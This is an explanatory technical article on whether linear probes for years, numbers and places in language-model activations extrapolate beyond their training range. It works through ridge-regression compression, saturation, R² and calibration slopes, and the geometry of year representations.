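# Do linear probes for numbers, years and places extrapolate beyond the range they were trained on?

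## What does it mean for a linear probe to extrapolate?

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts a known quantity, such as the year of an event, from the internal state of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network computes between its input and its output. The usual evidence that a network computes a quantity is that the probe predicts it accurately for items left out of training. This does not show how the probe behaves on values outside its training range. For example, a probe trained on events from the nineteenth century may date a 1950 event correctly, or place it in 1900 or some other year.

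Most of the networks in question are large language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of models, an activation has 4,096 entries in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Nobody assigns meanings to these entries. Any information about 1815 in the activation for "Battle of Waterloo" would be a by-product of training the model to predict text.

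### The probe and how researchers fit it

To build a probe for years, a researcher collects, say, a thousand events with known dates, runs each name through the model and stores the activation h of the last token at a chosen layer. The probe is the formula

ŷ = w·h + b

where ŷ is the predicted year, w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The model itself stays as it was. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their own probes sorted images into classes; for a year or a latitude, a regression takes the classifier's place. The comparison is apt except in one respect. A thermometer arrives with its scale already marked, whereas the scale of a probe comes entirely from the labelled examples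 in the fit.

Ordinary least squares chooses w and b so that the squared errors on those examples add up to as little as possible. With a thousand events and 4,096 weights that rule does not settle the matter, because infinitely many choices of w reproduce the training years exactly. Ridge regression settles it with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After subtracting the training mean from the years and from every entry of the activations, the solution is

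w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

with one event per row of H and I the identity matrix. The prediction for a new event is then ŷ = ȳ + w·(h − h̄), where ȳ is the mean training year and h̄ the mean training activation. Written this way, every prediction starts at the training mean and moves away from it only as far as w carries it. A larger λ means a shorter w, and so, as a rule, a smaller move.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted ridge probes of this kind to dates and coordinates in Llama-2. They chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training set, which fits the probe on all items but one, predicts the one left out, repeats this for every item, and keeps the λ with the smallest error. The left-out item nearly always has others on both sides of it, so the procedure picks the λ that works best inside the training range and never measures the error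 at 1950.

A good score shows that a researcher can decode the year from the activation, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, it does not show that the model relies on that information. A bad score is even harder to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the score as a function of the probe, the probe's data, the network and the network's training data. A change in any of these can lower the score, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the property is missing from the representation, though researchers have often read it that way.

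### Three ways to leave years out

Suppose the probe's data cover 1800 to 1900. There are three common ways to test it on events it was not fitted to, and they require very different things of the probe.

| Test design | Data for the fit | Test event | Nearest years in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random 80% of events from 1800–1900 | 1850 | 1849 and 1851, perhaps other events of 1850 |
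| Block holdout | Events from 1800–1900 without the 1840s | 1845 | 1839 and 1850 |
| Range holdout | Events from 1800–1900 | 1950 | 1900, on one side only |

Only the range holdout tests extrapolation in the label, meaning a prediction above the largest or below the smallest value in the fit. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) made the same distinction for integers in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*. They tested interpolation by shuffling the integers in an interval, fitting on 80% of them and testing on the rest, and they tested extrapolation on integers beyond either end. The term "held-out data" can refer to either test. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report an R² above 0.998 (1 is perfect) on held-out data for a probe of numerical size, but their test is not a range holdout, so the figure does not measure how well the probe predicts numbers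 larger than those in the fit.

Testing a probe on a decade missing from within its training range is a weaker test than testing it on the years after that range. A probe can date nineteenth-century events to within a few years even if the network's activations contain no scale of time, only a separate on/off feature for each decade, with no order among them. It does this by giving each feature a weight equal to that decade's distance from the mean. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same worry about maps. A probe could look up a country's latitude from a feature for membership of that country, so the geography would be in the probe and not in the network.

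If we leave the 1840s out of the fitting data, the feature for that decade is never active during fitting, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero. For an event of 1845, the probe then returns its constant, about 1850. The error is only about five years because 1845 happens to be close to that constant. If we had left out the 1810s instead, the error for an event of 1815 would have been about 35 years. For an event of 1950, the probe also returns about 1850, an error of about a century.

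So a block holdout is stricter than a random split, but how much stricter depends on where the block lies. Leaving out a block at the edge, such as the 1890s here, turns the test into a range holdout. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, century, decade or year at a time and averaged the results, which mixes a few edge blocks with many interior ones. For places, it is easy to misjudge which blocks are at the edge. Leaving out New Zealand doesn't test extrapolation to the far south, for example, because Argentina and Chile reach further south and stay in the fit.

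### Extrapolation in the label and in the activation

Machine learning also has a definition of extrapolation based on inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls a prediction interpolation only if the new input lies inside or on the convex hull of the dataset, the smallest convex region that contains all its points. The paper argues that this almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. By that definition, nearly every test of a probe on a raw activation would be extrapolation, whether the year was 1850 or 1950, so the word would no longer be useful here. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) objects that most test points do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better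 than being inside the hull does.

If an activation lies inside the hull, a linear probe's output for it cannot exceed the probe's largest output on the training events. Such an activation is a weighted average of training activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so the probe's output is the same weighted average of its training outputs. If those outputs run from about 1800 to about 1900, the probe can return 1950 only for an activation outside the hull. Being outside is not enough, because the activation has to lie further out in the direction of w, and most directions out of the hull in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to w.

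Materials scientists have had to separate these two senses, because the most valuable compound is often one with a property value beyond any on record. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extrapolation in a function's domain (new kinds of material) from extrapolation in its range (new property values). According to the paper, extrapolation in the domain often reduces to interpolation, because the new materials tend to stay within the distribution of the training representations. Testing a latitude probe on a country missing from its training data is much like this first kind of extrapolation.

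### The probe range and the network's own training text

Two ranges matter here, and a failure caused by one can easily be mistaken for a failure caused by the other. The probe range is the range of values in the data used to fit the probe, here 1800 to 1900. Pretraining coverage is how often a value occurs in the text used to train the network itself. The year 1950 is outside the probe range but well within the coverage of any large language model, since the training text includes a vast amount about the Korean War and the years around it. A lack of training text therefore cannot explain a failure at 1950. An event in 2150 would be outside both ranges. A riot in a small town in 1843 is inside the probe range, but it may appear in the training text only once or not at all, so a poor prediction for it is unsurprising.

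Researchers can set the probe range exactly, but they mostly have to guess at the coverage of the network's training text. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 page views over three years, as a proxy for whether a model would know of them. *Elicitation Matters* (2026), which asked language models directly to extend numerical functions, separated small inputs, which are likely to be common in pretraining text, from much larger ones. With numbers, the probe range and the coverage tend to end in the same region, because small numbers are both more common in text and the natural choice for fitting a probe. The two ranges are easier to separate with years, because an experimenter can end the probe's data at 1900 while the network's text covers more than a century beyond that.

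### Compression, saturation and overshoot

In a plot with the true year on the horizontal axis and the predicted year on the vertical axis, perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. Predictions deviate from it in three recurring ways.

When a probe compresses its predictions, a plot of predicted against true dates follows a line flatter than the diagonal. The line crosses the diagonal near the training mean, so the probe dates early events too late and late events too early, and the error grows steadily with distance from the mean.

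When a probe saturates, the points follow the diagonal through most of the probe range and then level off near its edge, so the predictions for 1920, 1950 and 1990 are all close to 1900. If the plot shows both ends of the range, the points form an S-shaped curve.

Overshoot is the opposite error, where points beyond the training range lie above the diagonal at the late end or below it at the early end. For example, the probe might predict 2000 for the year 1950.

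Saturation is also common outside language models. In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) held out molecules with rare property values, mostly at the two ends of each distribution, and tested more than 150 combinations of model and task. The models that did badly overwhelmingly produced the S-shaped plot: they grouped the extreme molecules together but did not extend their predictions past the training values. Segal and colleagues held out the 5% of materials with the highest values. In the cases they plot, predictions from ridge regression on descriptors of chemical composition stayed below the highest training value, as did those of two more elaborate models. Those inputs are not activations, so the result does not transfer directly to probes, but it shows that a linear model can saturate in practice even though its formula has no built-in maximum.

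Predictions are not always capped near the training range. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026), the predictions of one network trained end to end clustered near the training range of formation energies, −1.7 to 0.1 eV per atom. A separate regression on representations from other trained networks predicted values well beyond that range, with a typical error of 0.205 eV per atom and an R² of 0.975. The representations used, and how they were joined to the final regression, evidently mattered a good deal.

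### What R², rank correlation and calibration slope detect

Three numbers usually stand in for the plot. R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean of the test values:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ_test)²

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the predictions with the true order. The calibration slope is the slope of the line that best fits predictions plotted against true values. It is 1 when the scale is right and below 1 when the predictions are compressed.

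The name comes from medical statistics, where the axes are usually swapped. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, describe it as the slope of observed against estimated outcomes. On those axes, compression tends to give a slope above 1, so readers comparing the two literatures need to check which variable is on which axis.

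A probe fitted on the years 1800–1900, with a training mean of 1850, might make predictions that are only half as far from that mean as they should be. Such a probe could be tested on five later events.

| True year | Predicted year | Error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1880 | 30 |
| 1930 | 1890 | 40 |
| 1950 | 1900 | 50 |
| 1970 | 1910 | 60 |
| 1990 | 1920 | 70 |

The predictions are in the correct order, so the rank correlation is 1. They rise by 10 years for every 20 true years, so the calibration slope is 0.5. The squared errors add up to 13,500, and the squared distances of the true years from their mean, 1950, add up to 4,000. R² is therefore 1 − 13,500/4,000, or about −2.4.

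A negative R² looks like a mistake to anyone used to R² as a share of variance explained, which lies between 0 and 1. That reading holds for a least-squares fit with a constant, scored on its own training data. On new data R² has no lower limit, and a range holdout is close to the worst case for it. The benchmark is a guess at the mean of the test years, which nobody who fitted a probe on the nineteenth century could have known. For a probe with slope s and no other error, the arithmetic reduces to

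R² = 1 − (1 − s)²(1 + d²/v)

where d is the distance between the training mean and the test mean, and v is the variance of the test years. Here d is 100 and v is 800. Apply the same probe to 1810, 1830, 1850, 1870 and 1890, and d is zero, so R² is 0.75. Nothing about the probe has changed between the two tests. Its slope is 0.5 in both, and a paper that reported only the 0.75 would give no hint of what happens in 1950.

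R² can also overstate how well a probe extrapolates. If we add the mirror images of the five late events, 1710 to 1790, and score all ten together, the test mean returns to 1850, d returns to zero, and R² returns to 0.75, although every prediction is as far off as before. Antoniuk and colleagues found that pooling the two tails inflates R² in their molecular data, so they score the upper and lower tails separately and average the results.

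Rank correlation misses any distortion that keeps the predictions in order. That includes all compression, and even saturation if the predictions still rise slightly. The slope misses a constant shift, so a probe that dates every event 40 years too late still has a slope of exactly 1. Medical statisticians pair the slope with a measure of that shift, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* calls calibration-in-the-large and whose ideal value is 0. A single slope over a wide interval also can't distinguish compression from saturation. Computing separate slopes inside and outside the probe range does, because compression gives similar slopes in both, while saturation makes the slope drop from near 1 inside to near 0 outside.

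### A bent scale or a bad fit?

If a linear probe fitted on the years 1800–1900 predicts 1900 for the year 1950, the network may not encode years linearly, or it may do so and the fit failed to recover that encoding.

A straight scale means that the activation for an event of year y has the form h = h₀ + y·u + r, where u is one fixed direction and r is everything else about the event. If some weight vector w satisfies w·u = 1 and ignores r, a probe using it predicts the year as accurately for events in 1950 as for events in 1850. The regression may still find a different vector, either because a large λ shrinks the weights or because the regression relies on features that track the date only within the nineteenth century, such as an association with steam railways. In either case, the probe causes the failure to extrapolate, and a better fit would fix it.

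Alternatively, the direction may turn as the year advances, so that no single w works for both centuries. Something like this is plausible for numbers, since *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) decodes them accurately with probes built from sine waves. Whether a representation is straight also depends on the choice of label. Yuchi and colleagues fit the logarithm of a number's size, and a representation that is straight in the logarithm is curved in the number itself.

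A low score outside the range is not enough to tell which of these accounts is right. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to a robot-control model to decode an object's position in ordinary scenes, then applied them to scenes with changes such as different lighting or camera angles. The median R² fell to −1.32 at one point in the model and −3.33 at another. Probes fitted afresh on the altered scenes recovered much of the loss in most cases, so the position could still be decoded, but the old weights no longer matched it. This was not a range holdout, because the scenes changed and the range of the coordinates did not, but it shows that a strongly negative R² does not mean the information has gone.

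In 2019, Wallace and colleagues asked whether failures on large numbers came from the model or from the embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. They fitted probing models on integers between −500 and 500 and tested them on integers as far out as ±2,000. With vectors from BERT, an early language model, the predictions mostly stayed near the highest training value. With word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the predictions fell as the true number rose. Because the same fitting procedure failed differently on the two kinds of vectors, the embeddings must have contributed to the failures, but the comparison doesn't show how much the fitting contributed.

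## How can the fitting procedure alone compress a probe's predictions?

A probe can misread values outside its range even if the network represents them on a perfectly straight scale. On such a scale, with random noise e in place of everything else about the event, the activation is

h = h₀ + y·u + e

The direction u is the same in 1850 and 1950, so any failure at 1950 must come from the fit. We can calculate the size of that failure with a few lines of algebra.

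### The slope of a ridge probe on a straight representation

Let V be the variance of the years in the probe range, n the number of events, and s the length of u, which is how far the activation moves when the year goes up by one. The noise has variance σ² in every direction. If u were known exactly, reading the year off along it would give a typical error of τ = σ/s years.

Only the direction of u has any true relation to the year, so in a large sample ridge regression puts practically all its weight there. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out how large that weight is. They split the activations into principal components, perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated, and show that ridge regression sets the weight on each component separately:

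weight = covariance with the label / (variance along the component + λ/n)

An event's coordinate along u is s·y plus noise of variance σ². Its covariance with the year is therefore sV and its variance is s²V + σ², which gives a weight of sV/(s²V + σ² + λ/n). When the year goes up by one, the coordinate goes up by s, and the prediction goes up by s times the weight. That product is the calibration slope, and dividing top and bottom by s² gives

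slope = V / (V + τ² + λ/(n·s²))

The slope is below 1 whenever the activations contain noise or the fit has a penalty. If λ stays fixed, collecting more events shrinks the penalty term but not the noise term τ². Errors in the labels, such as wrong birth dates in a database, do not appear in the formula. They make the fitted weights less certain but do not flatten the line on average. Charles Spearman described the flattening from noisy inputs in 1904, and statisticians now call it attenuation or regression dilution.

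Real noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Without a penalty (λ = 0), the formula still holds if τ² is the noise variance of the most precise unbiased linear estimate of the year. With a penalty, the exact slope depends on how the noise is distributed across directions.

### Why the slope equals R² when there is no penalty

When λ is zero, the slope is b = V/(V + τ²). Each prediction's distance from the mean is b times the sum of the true distance and the noise, so the predictions have variance b²(V + τ²) = bV. In a least-squares fit, R² is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance V of the labels, so R² equals b.

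On the training data, the equality holds for every least-squares fit with a constant, whether or not the representation is straight. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* derives it for one predictor. If predictor and label have correlation r, an item one standard deviation above the mean on the predictor gets a prediction r standard deviations above the mean label. An item one standard deviation above the mean on the label is, on average, r standard deviations above the mean on the predictor, so its prediction is, on average, only r² standard deviations above the mean label.

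That paper is about brain age, the prediction of people's ages from brain scans, where compression makes the predicted ages too high for young people and too low for old people. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* covers ages 7 to 20, and its predictions had an R² of 0.76 and a slope against true age of 0.77.

The same arithmetic suggests roughly how much compression to expect from published probes. On random splits with Llama-2-70b, Gurnee and Tegmark obtained an R² of 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.746 for the dates of news headlines. With the smallest Llama-2 model, the R² for headlines was 0.564. If those headlines were spread evenly over 2010 to 2020, a probe with a slope of 0.564 would date a headline from the last days of 2020 to the second half of 2018.

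It also weakens their argument that the probe needs extra parameters to convert the model's scale into calendar years or coordinates. They inferred this because rank correlation rose much faster than R² as they gave the probe more principal components. Some gap would appear even without that need, because R² for a least-squares probe is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 goes with an R² of only 0.49.

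### A worked example

Suppose events are spread evenly over the probe range, the noise is 20 years and there is no penalty. The variance of evenly spread values is the squared width of the range divided by 12.

| | Fitted on 1800–1900 | Fitted on 1700–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Label variance V | 833 | 3,333 |
| Slope, and R² inside the range | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Reading of 1900 | 1884 | 1889 |
| Reading of 1950 | 1918 | 1934 |
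| Reading of 2000 | 1951 | 1979 |

The representation is identical in the two columns. Adding a century of older events makes the probe's prediction for the year 2000 more accurate by 28 years, because the wider range makes V larger relative to the noise. It also raises R² from 0.68 to 0.89, so a difference in R² between two datasets need not reflect any difference in how the network represents them. *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* similarly warns that correlations weaken when the test sample covers a narrower range of ages.

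When an activation along u corresponds to 1900, the first probe predicts a date 16 years too early, even though 1900 is within its training range. Least squares produces this error because the dataset stops at 1900. The training events with that activation either happened in 1900 or happened earlier and had noise that pushed their activations up, so their true dates average about 1884. That makes 1884 the right guess for an event drawn from the nineteenth century. The probe lowers its prediction in the same way for a 1950 event whose activation corresponds to 1950, but there the adjustment is a mistake.

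So the probe's predictions are compressed but still well calibrated in one sense. Among events that it dates to 1884, the average true date is about 1884. Medical statisticians plot true values against predictions. On that plot, an unpenalised least-squares probe has a slope of exactly 1 on its training data, so the compression doesn't show.

A penalty flattens the line further. If λ/(n·s²) is 400, the same as τ² here, the first probe's slope drops from 0.68 to 0.51, and its prediction for 2000 falls from 1951 to 1927. R² inside the range only drops from 0.68 to 0.64. Cross-validation therefore barely distinguishes the two probes, even though their predictions for 2000 differ by about 25 years.

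The effect of λ depends on how λ/n compares with the variance of the activations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which applied ridge probes for places and dates to transformer activations, searched penalties from 0.01 to 100,000. Emneby and colleagues fitted birth years between 1900 and 1999 to 8,000 activations from Llama-2-7B and settled on λ = 10,000, so λ/n was 1.25. The activations had a variance of 3.83 along the probe's direction. If that direction is treated as a principal component, the penalty multiplies its weight by 3.83/(3.83 + 1.25), or about 0.75, which reduces the slope by about a quarter on top of the loss from noise. They chose λ by how well the model's output followed edits to the activations along the probe's direction, rather than by how accurately the probe predicted dates.

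### Why shrinkage does not produce saturation

Under these assumptions, the average prediction for every y is ȳ + slope·(y − ȳ), a straight line with no bend at the edge of the probe range. The error at 2000 is three times the error at 1900 because 2000 is three times as far from 1850. If the noise grew after 1900, the predictions would scatter more widely, but their average would stay on the same line.

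Shrinkage can therefore explain compression but not saturation. Comparing the slopes inside and outside the probe's training range shows which of the two is present.

### Fitting the activations from the years instead

Chemists face a similar choice when they calibrate an instrument on samples of known concentration. In inverse calibration, they regress the known concentrations on the readings and apply the result to new readings, which is also how an ordinary probe works. In classical calibration, they regress the readings on the known concentrations and then solve the fitted equation for the concentration.

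To apply the classical method to a probe, a researcher fits every entry of the activation as a linear function of the year. The fitted slopes form an estimate û of the direction u. For a new activation, the prediction is the year whose fitted activation lies closest:

ŷ = ȳ + û·(h − h̄)/‖û‖²

The noise in h is now noise in the outcome of the regression, where it doesn't bias the slope. If û is close to u, one more year raises û·h by about s² and the prediction by about one year, both inside and outside the training range. In the worked example, the probe's predictions for 2000 would average 2000.

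The price is that the noise passes into the predictions at full strength, where the ordinary probe would have shrunk it along with everything else. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors in years for probes fitted on 1800–1900:

| Events tested | Ordinary probe | Classical calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All of 1800–1900 | 16 | 20 |
| 1850 | 14 | 20 |
| 1900 | 21 | 20 |
| 1950 | 35 | 20 |
| 2000 | 50 | 20 |

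The classical method becomes more accurate than the other method beyond a distance of √(2V + τ²) from the training mean, which here is about 45 years, just short of the edge of the training range. On a random split, however, its R² is lower, at 0.52 against 0.68. A researcher who chose by that score would pick the other method, whose prediction for the year 2000 is off by about 50 years.

Classical calibration also needs a good estimate of u. Errors in the d entries of the estimate û add to ‖û‖². If the noise is equal in every direction, they reduce the slope to roughly V/(V + τ²d/n). With 4,096 dimensions, the slope is 0.98 for 100,000 events but 0.34 for 1,000. An ordinary unpenalised probe trained on 1,000 events has about the same slope on new events if it uses the shortest weight vector that fits the training events exactly. It then predicts 1901 for an event from 2000. In real activations,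 a few directions hold much of the variance, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than 4,096.

Activations also contain much besides the label. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fitted activations from labels to measure how much of the activations' variance the labels explain. With DINOv3, a pretrained image model, ordinary linear probes recovered twelve position coordinates in drawn scenes with an average R² of 0.88, but the same coordinates explained only 18% of the activations' variance. Any part of the other 82% that lies along û becomes error in the inverted fit. Giving less weight to noisy directions avoids much of this error, but it requires estimating the noise's covariance matrix, which has 4,096 by 4,096 entries for Llama-2-7B.

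A simpler remedy is to stretch the predictions of an ordinary probe. In brain-age research, *White matter brain age as a biomarker of cerebrovascular burden* fits the line ŷ = αy + β on validation data, then subtracts β from each new prediction and divides by α. On a straight representation this brings the slope back to 1, but the predictions again have the full 20 years of noise. The method assumes, as the paper notes, that α and β also hold for the test set, which is the point in dispute for years beyond the probe's training range.

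Stretching predictions can make them much less accurate where the labels vary little. In *MRI‐informed cortical features for brain age prediction in age‐specific adulthoods*, a correction with coefficients from the training data lowered R² from 0.16 to −0.35 for people aged 18 to 38, and from 0.48 to −0.40 for those aged 58 to 78. Reports of large gains deserve some suspicion. The study of 7-to-20-year-olds reports that its correction raised the correlation between predicted and true age from 0.87 to 0.92. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another cannot change a correlation, so the correction must have used further information, presumably each participant's true age. If so, the same method could not correct a probe's estimate for an event whose true date is unknown.

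### Weights that agree inside the range and disagree outside

Besides noise unrelated to the year, activations contain features that follow the year over some range and then stop or speed up. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, one that always equals the year and one that equals it only from 1800 to 1900. Any two weights that add up to 1 would then fit the nineteenth century perfectly, but different pairs can give very different predictions for an event in 1950.

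| Weights on the two coordinates | If the second stays at 1900 | If the second rises three times as fast after 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1950 | 1950 |
| ½ and ½ | 1925 | 2000 |
| 0 and 1 | 1900 | 2050 |
| 2 and −1 | 2000 | 1850 |

Statisticians call such a fit underdetermined. A small ridge penalty selects weights of ½ and ½, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares, but the data from 1800 to 1900 can't show whether this choice is a good one. The probe may overshoot or saturate on later years. For example, a probe with all its weight on a coordinate that stays at 1900 predicts 1900 for every later year. Unlike shrinkage, choosing the wrong feature can therefore make a probe's predictions level off, even though the network's first coordinate is linear in the year.

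With thousands of dimensions, much of the probe's freedom to fit the data lies in directions along which the training activations hardly vary. Emneby and colleagues explain why an unpenalised probe puts large weights on these directions. In any finite sample, a direction unrelated to the label still has a small accidental covariance with it, proportional to the direction's standard deviation. Least squares divides that covariance by the direction's variance, so the weight grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. This does little harm on the training data, but if the direction varies a hundred times as much on new data, its contribution to the predictions is a hundred times as large.

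In Llama-2-7B, they found that only 120 of 4,096 principal components had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero. On a random split, the unpenalised probe's squared error was 0.05 of the label variance on the training names and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. The unpenalised probe's larger increase shows how much of its fit was accidental. These errors don't measure extrapolation, since all the birth years were between 1900 and 1999.

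A ridge penalty mostly shrinks weights along directions in which the activations vary little. Along the unpenalised probe's direction, the activations had a variance of 0.021. With λ/n at 1.25, ridge regression multiplies the weight on a component with that variance by less than 0.02, and the weight on a component with a variance of 3.83 by 0.75. This suppresses the accidental weights almost entirely but also causes some compression along the useful direction. Lowering λ to remove that compression brings back the accidental weights.

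### Overshoot when the data change

Several groups reported in 2026 that probes fitted on one dataset gave wild predictions on a different kind of data. None of these results comes from a range holdout, because the labels stayed within the training range.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, predicted language learners' writing proficiency on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, using essays from nine collections in seven languages. When test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, a linear probe on Qwen3-4B, an embedding model, occasionally predicted levels below the bottom or above the top of the scale. Such predictions were far more common when the test essays came from a collection left out of the fit, especially in layers after the 25th. The probe had 2,560 weights, a penalty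 of λ = 1 and roughly 5,000 training essays. λ/n was therefore about 0.0002, so the penalty had little effect in any direction with a variance much above that.

Kutluozen and colleagues trained position probes on one drawing style and tested them on another with the same layout of people and animals. R² fell as low as −58.8, even though they had centred the activations within each style, which removes a constant shift. After they rescaled the probe's output on half of the new scenes, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. A wrong scale therefore explains most of the drop in R², but not all of it, since the same image model had reached 0.82 within a style.

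Compression could not have produced the R² of −58.8. If the test labels have the same mean as the training labels, a probe that merely shrinks its predictions toward that mean can do no worse than guess the mean every time, which gives an R² of 0. A score of −58.8 requires a typical error of nearly eight standard deviations of the labels. In a range holdout, where the mean does change, compression alone can give a strongly negative R², so such a score can result from predictions that vary too little or too much.

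Ruiz and colleagues fitted their position probes without a penalty before applying them to altered robot scenes. The negative R² they found is consistent with either overshoot or a constant shift in the predictions. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) also reports negative R², for a probe of the time-series model Toto on two outside datasets. The paper attributes this to weights and standardisation that do not carry over, and does not conclude that Toto's activations lack the information.

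A milder drop may have nothing to do with the probe. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a change in the data lowered a probe's R² for the logarithm of one quantity from 0.64 to 0.40 in the largest model tested. The paper points out that the raw score cannot show whether the representation got worse or the new data contained less information about the quantity.

### What a logarithmic target does to the errors

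Researchers who probe for the size of numbers often fit log y instead of y. The slope formula then applies to log y, and a constant error in log y becomes a constant ratio between the predicted and true values of y. Overestimating log₁₀ y by 0.1 makes the prediction about 26% too high, an error of about 260 when the true value is 1,000 and 260,000 when it is 1,000,000.

Compression also looks different. A probe with slope b on the log scale predicts

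ŷ = G^(1−b)·y^b

where G is the geometric mean of the training numbers. Suppose the training numbers run from 1 to 1,000, spread evenly in the logarithm, so that G is about 32, and let b be 0.9. The probe reads 1,000 as about 710, 10,000 as about 5,600 and a million as about 355,000. On a log–log plot the predictions form a straight line only slightly flatter than the diagonal. On ordinary axes they form a curve that keeps bending away from the diagonal, and a reader could take it for the beginning of saturation, although the predictions never stop rising.

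The probe makes larger errors when its target is linear on one scale and the network's representation is linear on another. The figures below are for a case with no noise and training numbers spread evenly up to 1,000.

| Representation is straight in | Probe fitted on | Reading of 1,000 | Reading of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | y | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| y | log y | about 1,650 | about 33,000 |
| log y | y | 750 | about 920 |
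| log y | log y | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the second row, the probe extends a straight line in log y, so its predictions grow exponentially when converted back to numbers. In the third row, each doubling of the true number adds only about 173 to the prediction, so the probe predicts roughly 1,330 for 10,000. The choice between y and log y hardly matters for calendar years, because the logarithm is almost straight between 1800 and 1900. A noise-free probe fitted on log y over that range would predict about 2006 for the year 2000.

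## How can the shape of the representation make a probe level off?

The shape of the representation can explain a plot that follows the diagonal through the nineteenth century and then goes flat, which shrinkage cannot. Even if the activations contain no noise and the probe dates every event from 1800 to 1900 almost perfectly, it may still place 1950 near 1900. This can happen if the activations for successive years lie along a curve, or if the network uses a separate feature for each period.

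### How co-occurrence puts years on a curve

As the year increases, the activations trace a curve called a representation manifold. For latitude and longitude together, the manifold is a surface. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape of such curves from how often words appear near each other in text.

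They worked it out for word embeddings of the word2vec kind. Let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the frequencies of the two words on their own. The score

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

compares the pair with chance. It is 0 for a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that does so three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs. Earlier research had shown that word2vec in effect picks vectors whose dot products match these scores as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

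An eigenvector of M is a list of values, one per word, that are all scaled by the same factor, called the eigenvalue, when the list is multiplied by M. Each coordinate of the embeddings is an eigenvector multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, so we can find the curve on which the years lie by finding the eigenvectors of their table of scores.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the score of two years depends only on the gap between them, so 1810 and 1815 score the same as 1890 and 1895. For months, which form a ring, this assumption alone fixes the eigenvectors of the table of scores. Shifting every month one place along the ring leaves the table unchanged, so the eigenvectors are the patterns that keep their form under such a shift, which are sine and cosine waves. The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, and the next two go round a circle twice a year.

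A sequence of years has two ends, so the argument also needs a formula for how the score declines. In Wikipedia it falls roughly as e^(−d/σ) plus a constant, where d is the gap and σ is the gap over which the exponential drops to 37% of its starting value. If the years run from x = −1 to x = 1, an eigenvector φ with eigenvalue λ satisfies

∫ e^(−|x−z|/σ) φ(z) dz = λφ(x)

with the integral taken from −1 to 1. Differentiating twice turns this into φ″ = −k²φ, the equation of a vibrating string, so the solutions are waves again. The two ends determine which frequencies k are possible. Once the mean is subtracted, the coordinates of year x are, apart from a normalising factor,

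a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂(cos(k₂x) − c₂), a₃ sin(k₃x), …  with aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²))

where c₂ is the mean of the cosine. The amplitude aₙ shrinks as the frequency grows, so slow waves dominate. The first coordinate rises through most of the range. The second has the same value at both ends, which bends the line into a horseshoe, and the later ones add ripples.

To check this, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and plotted those for the years 1700 to 2020. The years followed the predicted curves, apart from kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles breaks the symmetry. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, activations for prompts such as "In the year 1776" formed a similar open loop. Because the model reads years digit by digit, its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are also similar, a pattern the theory does not cover.

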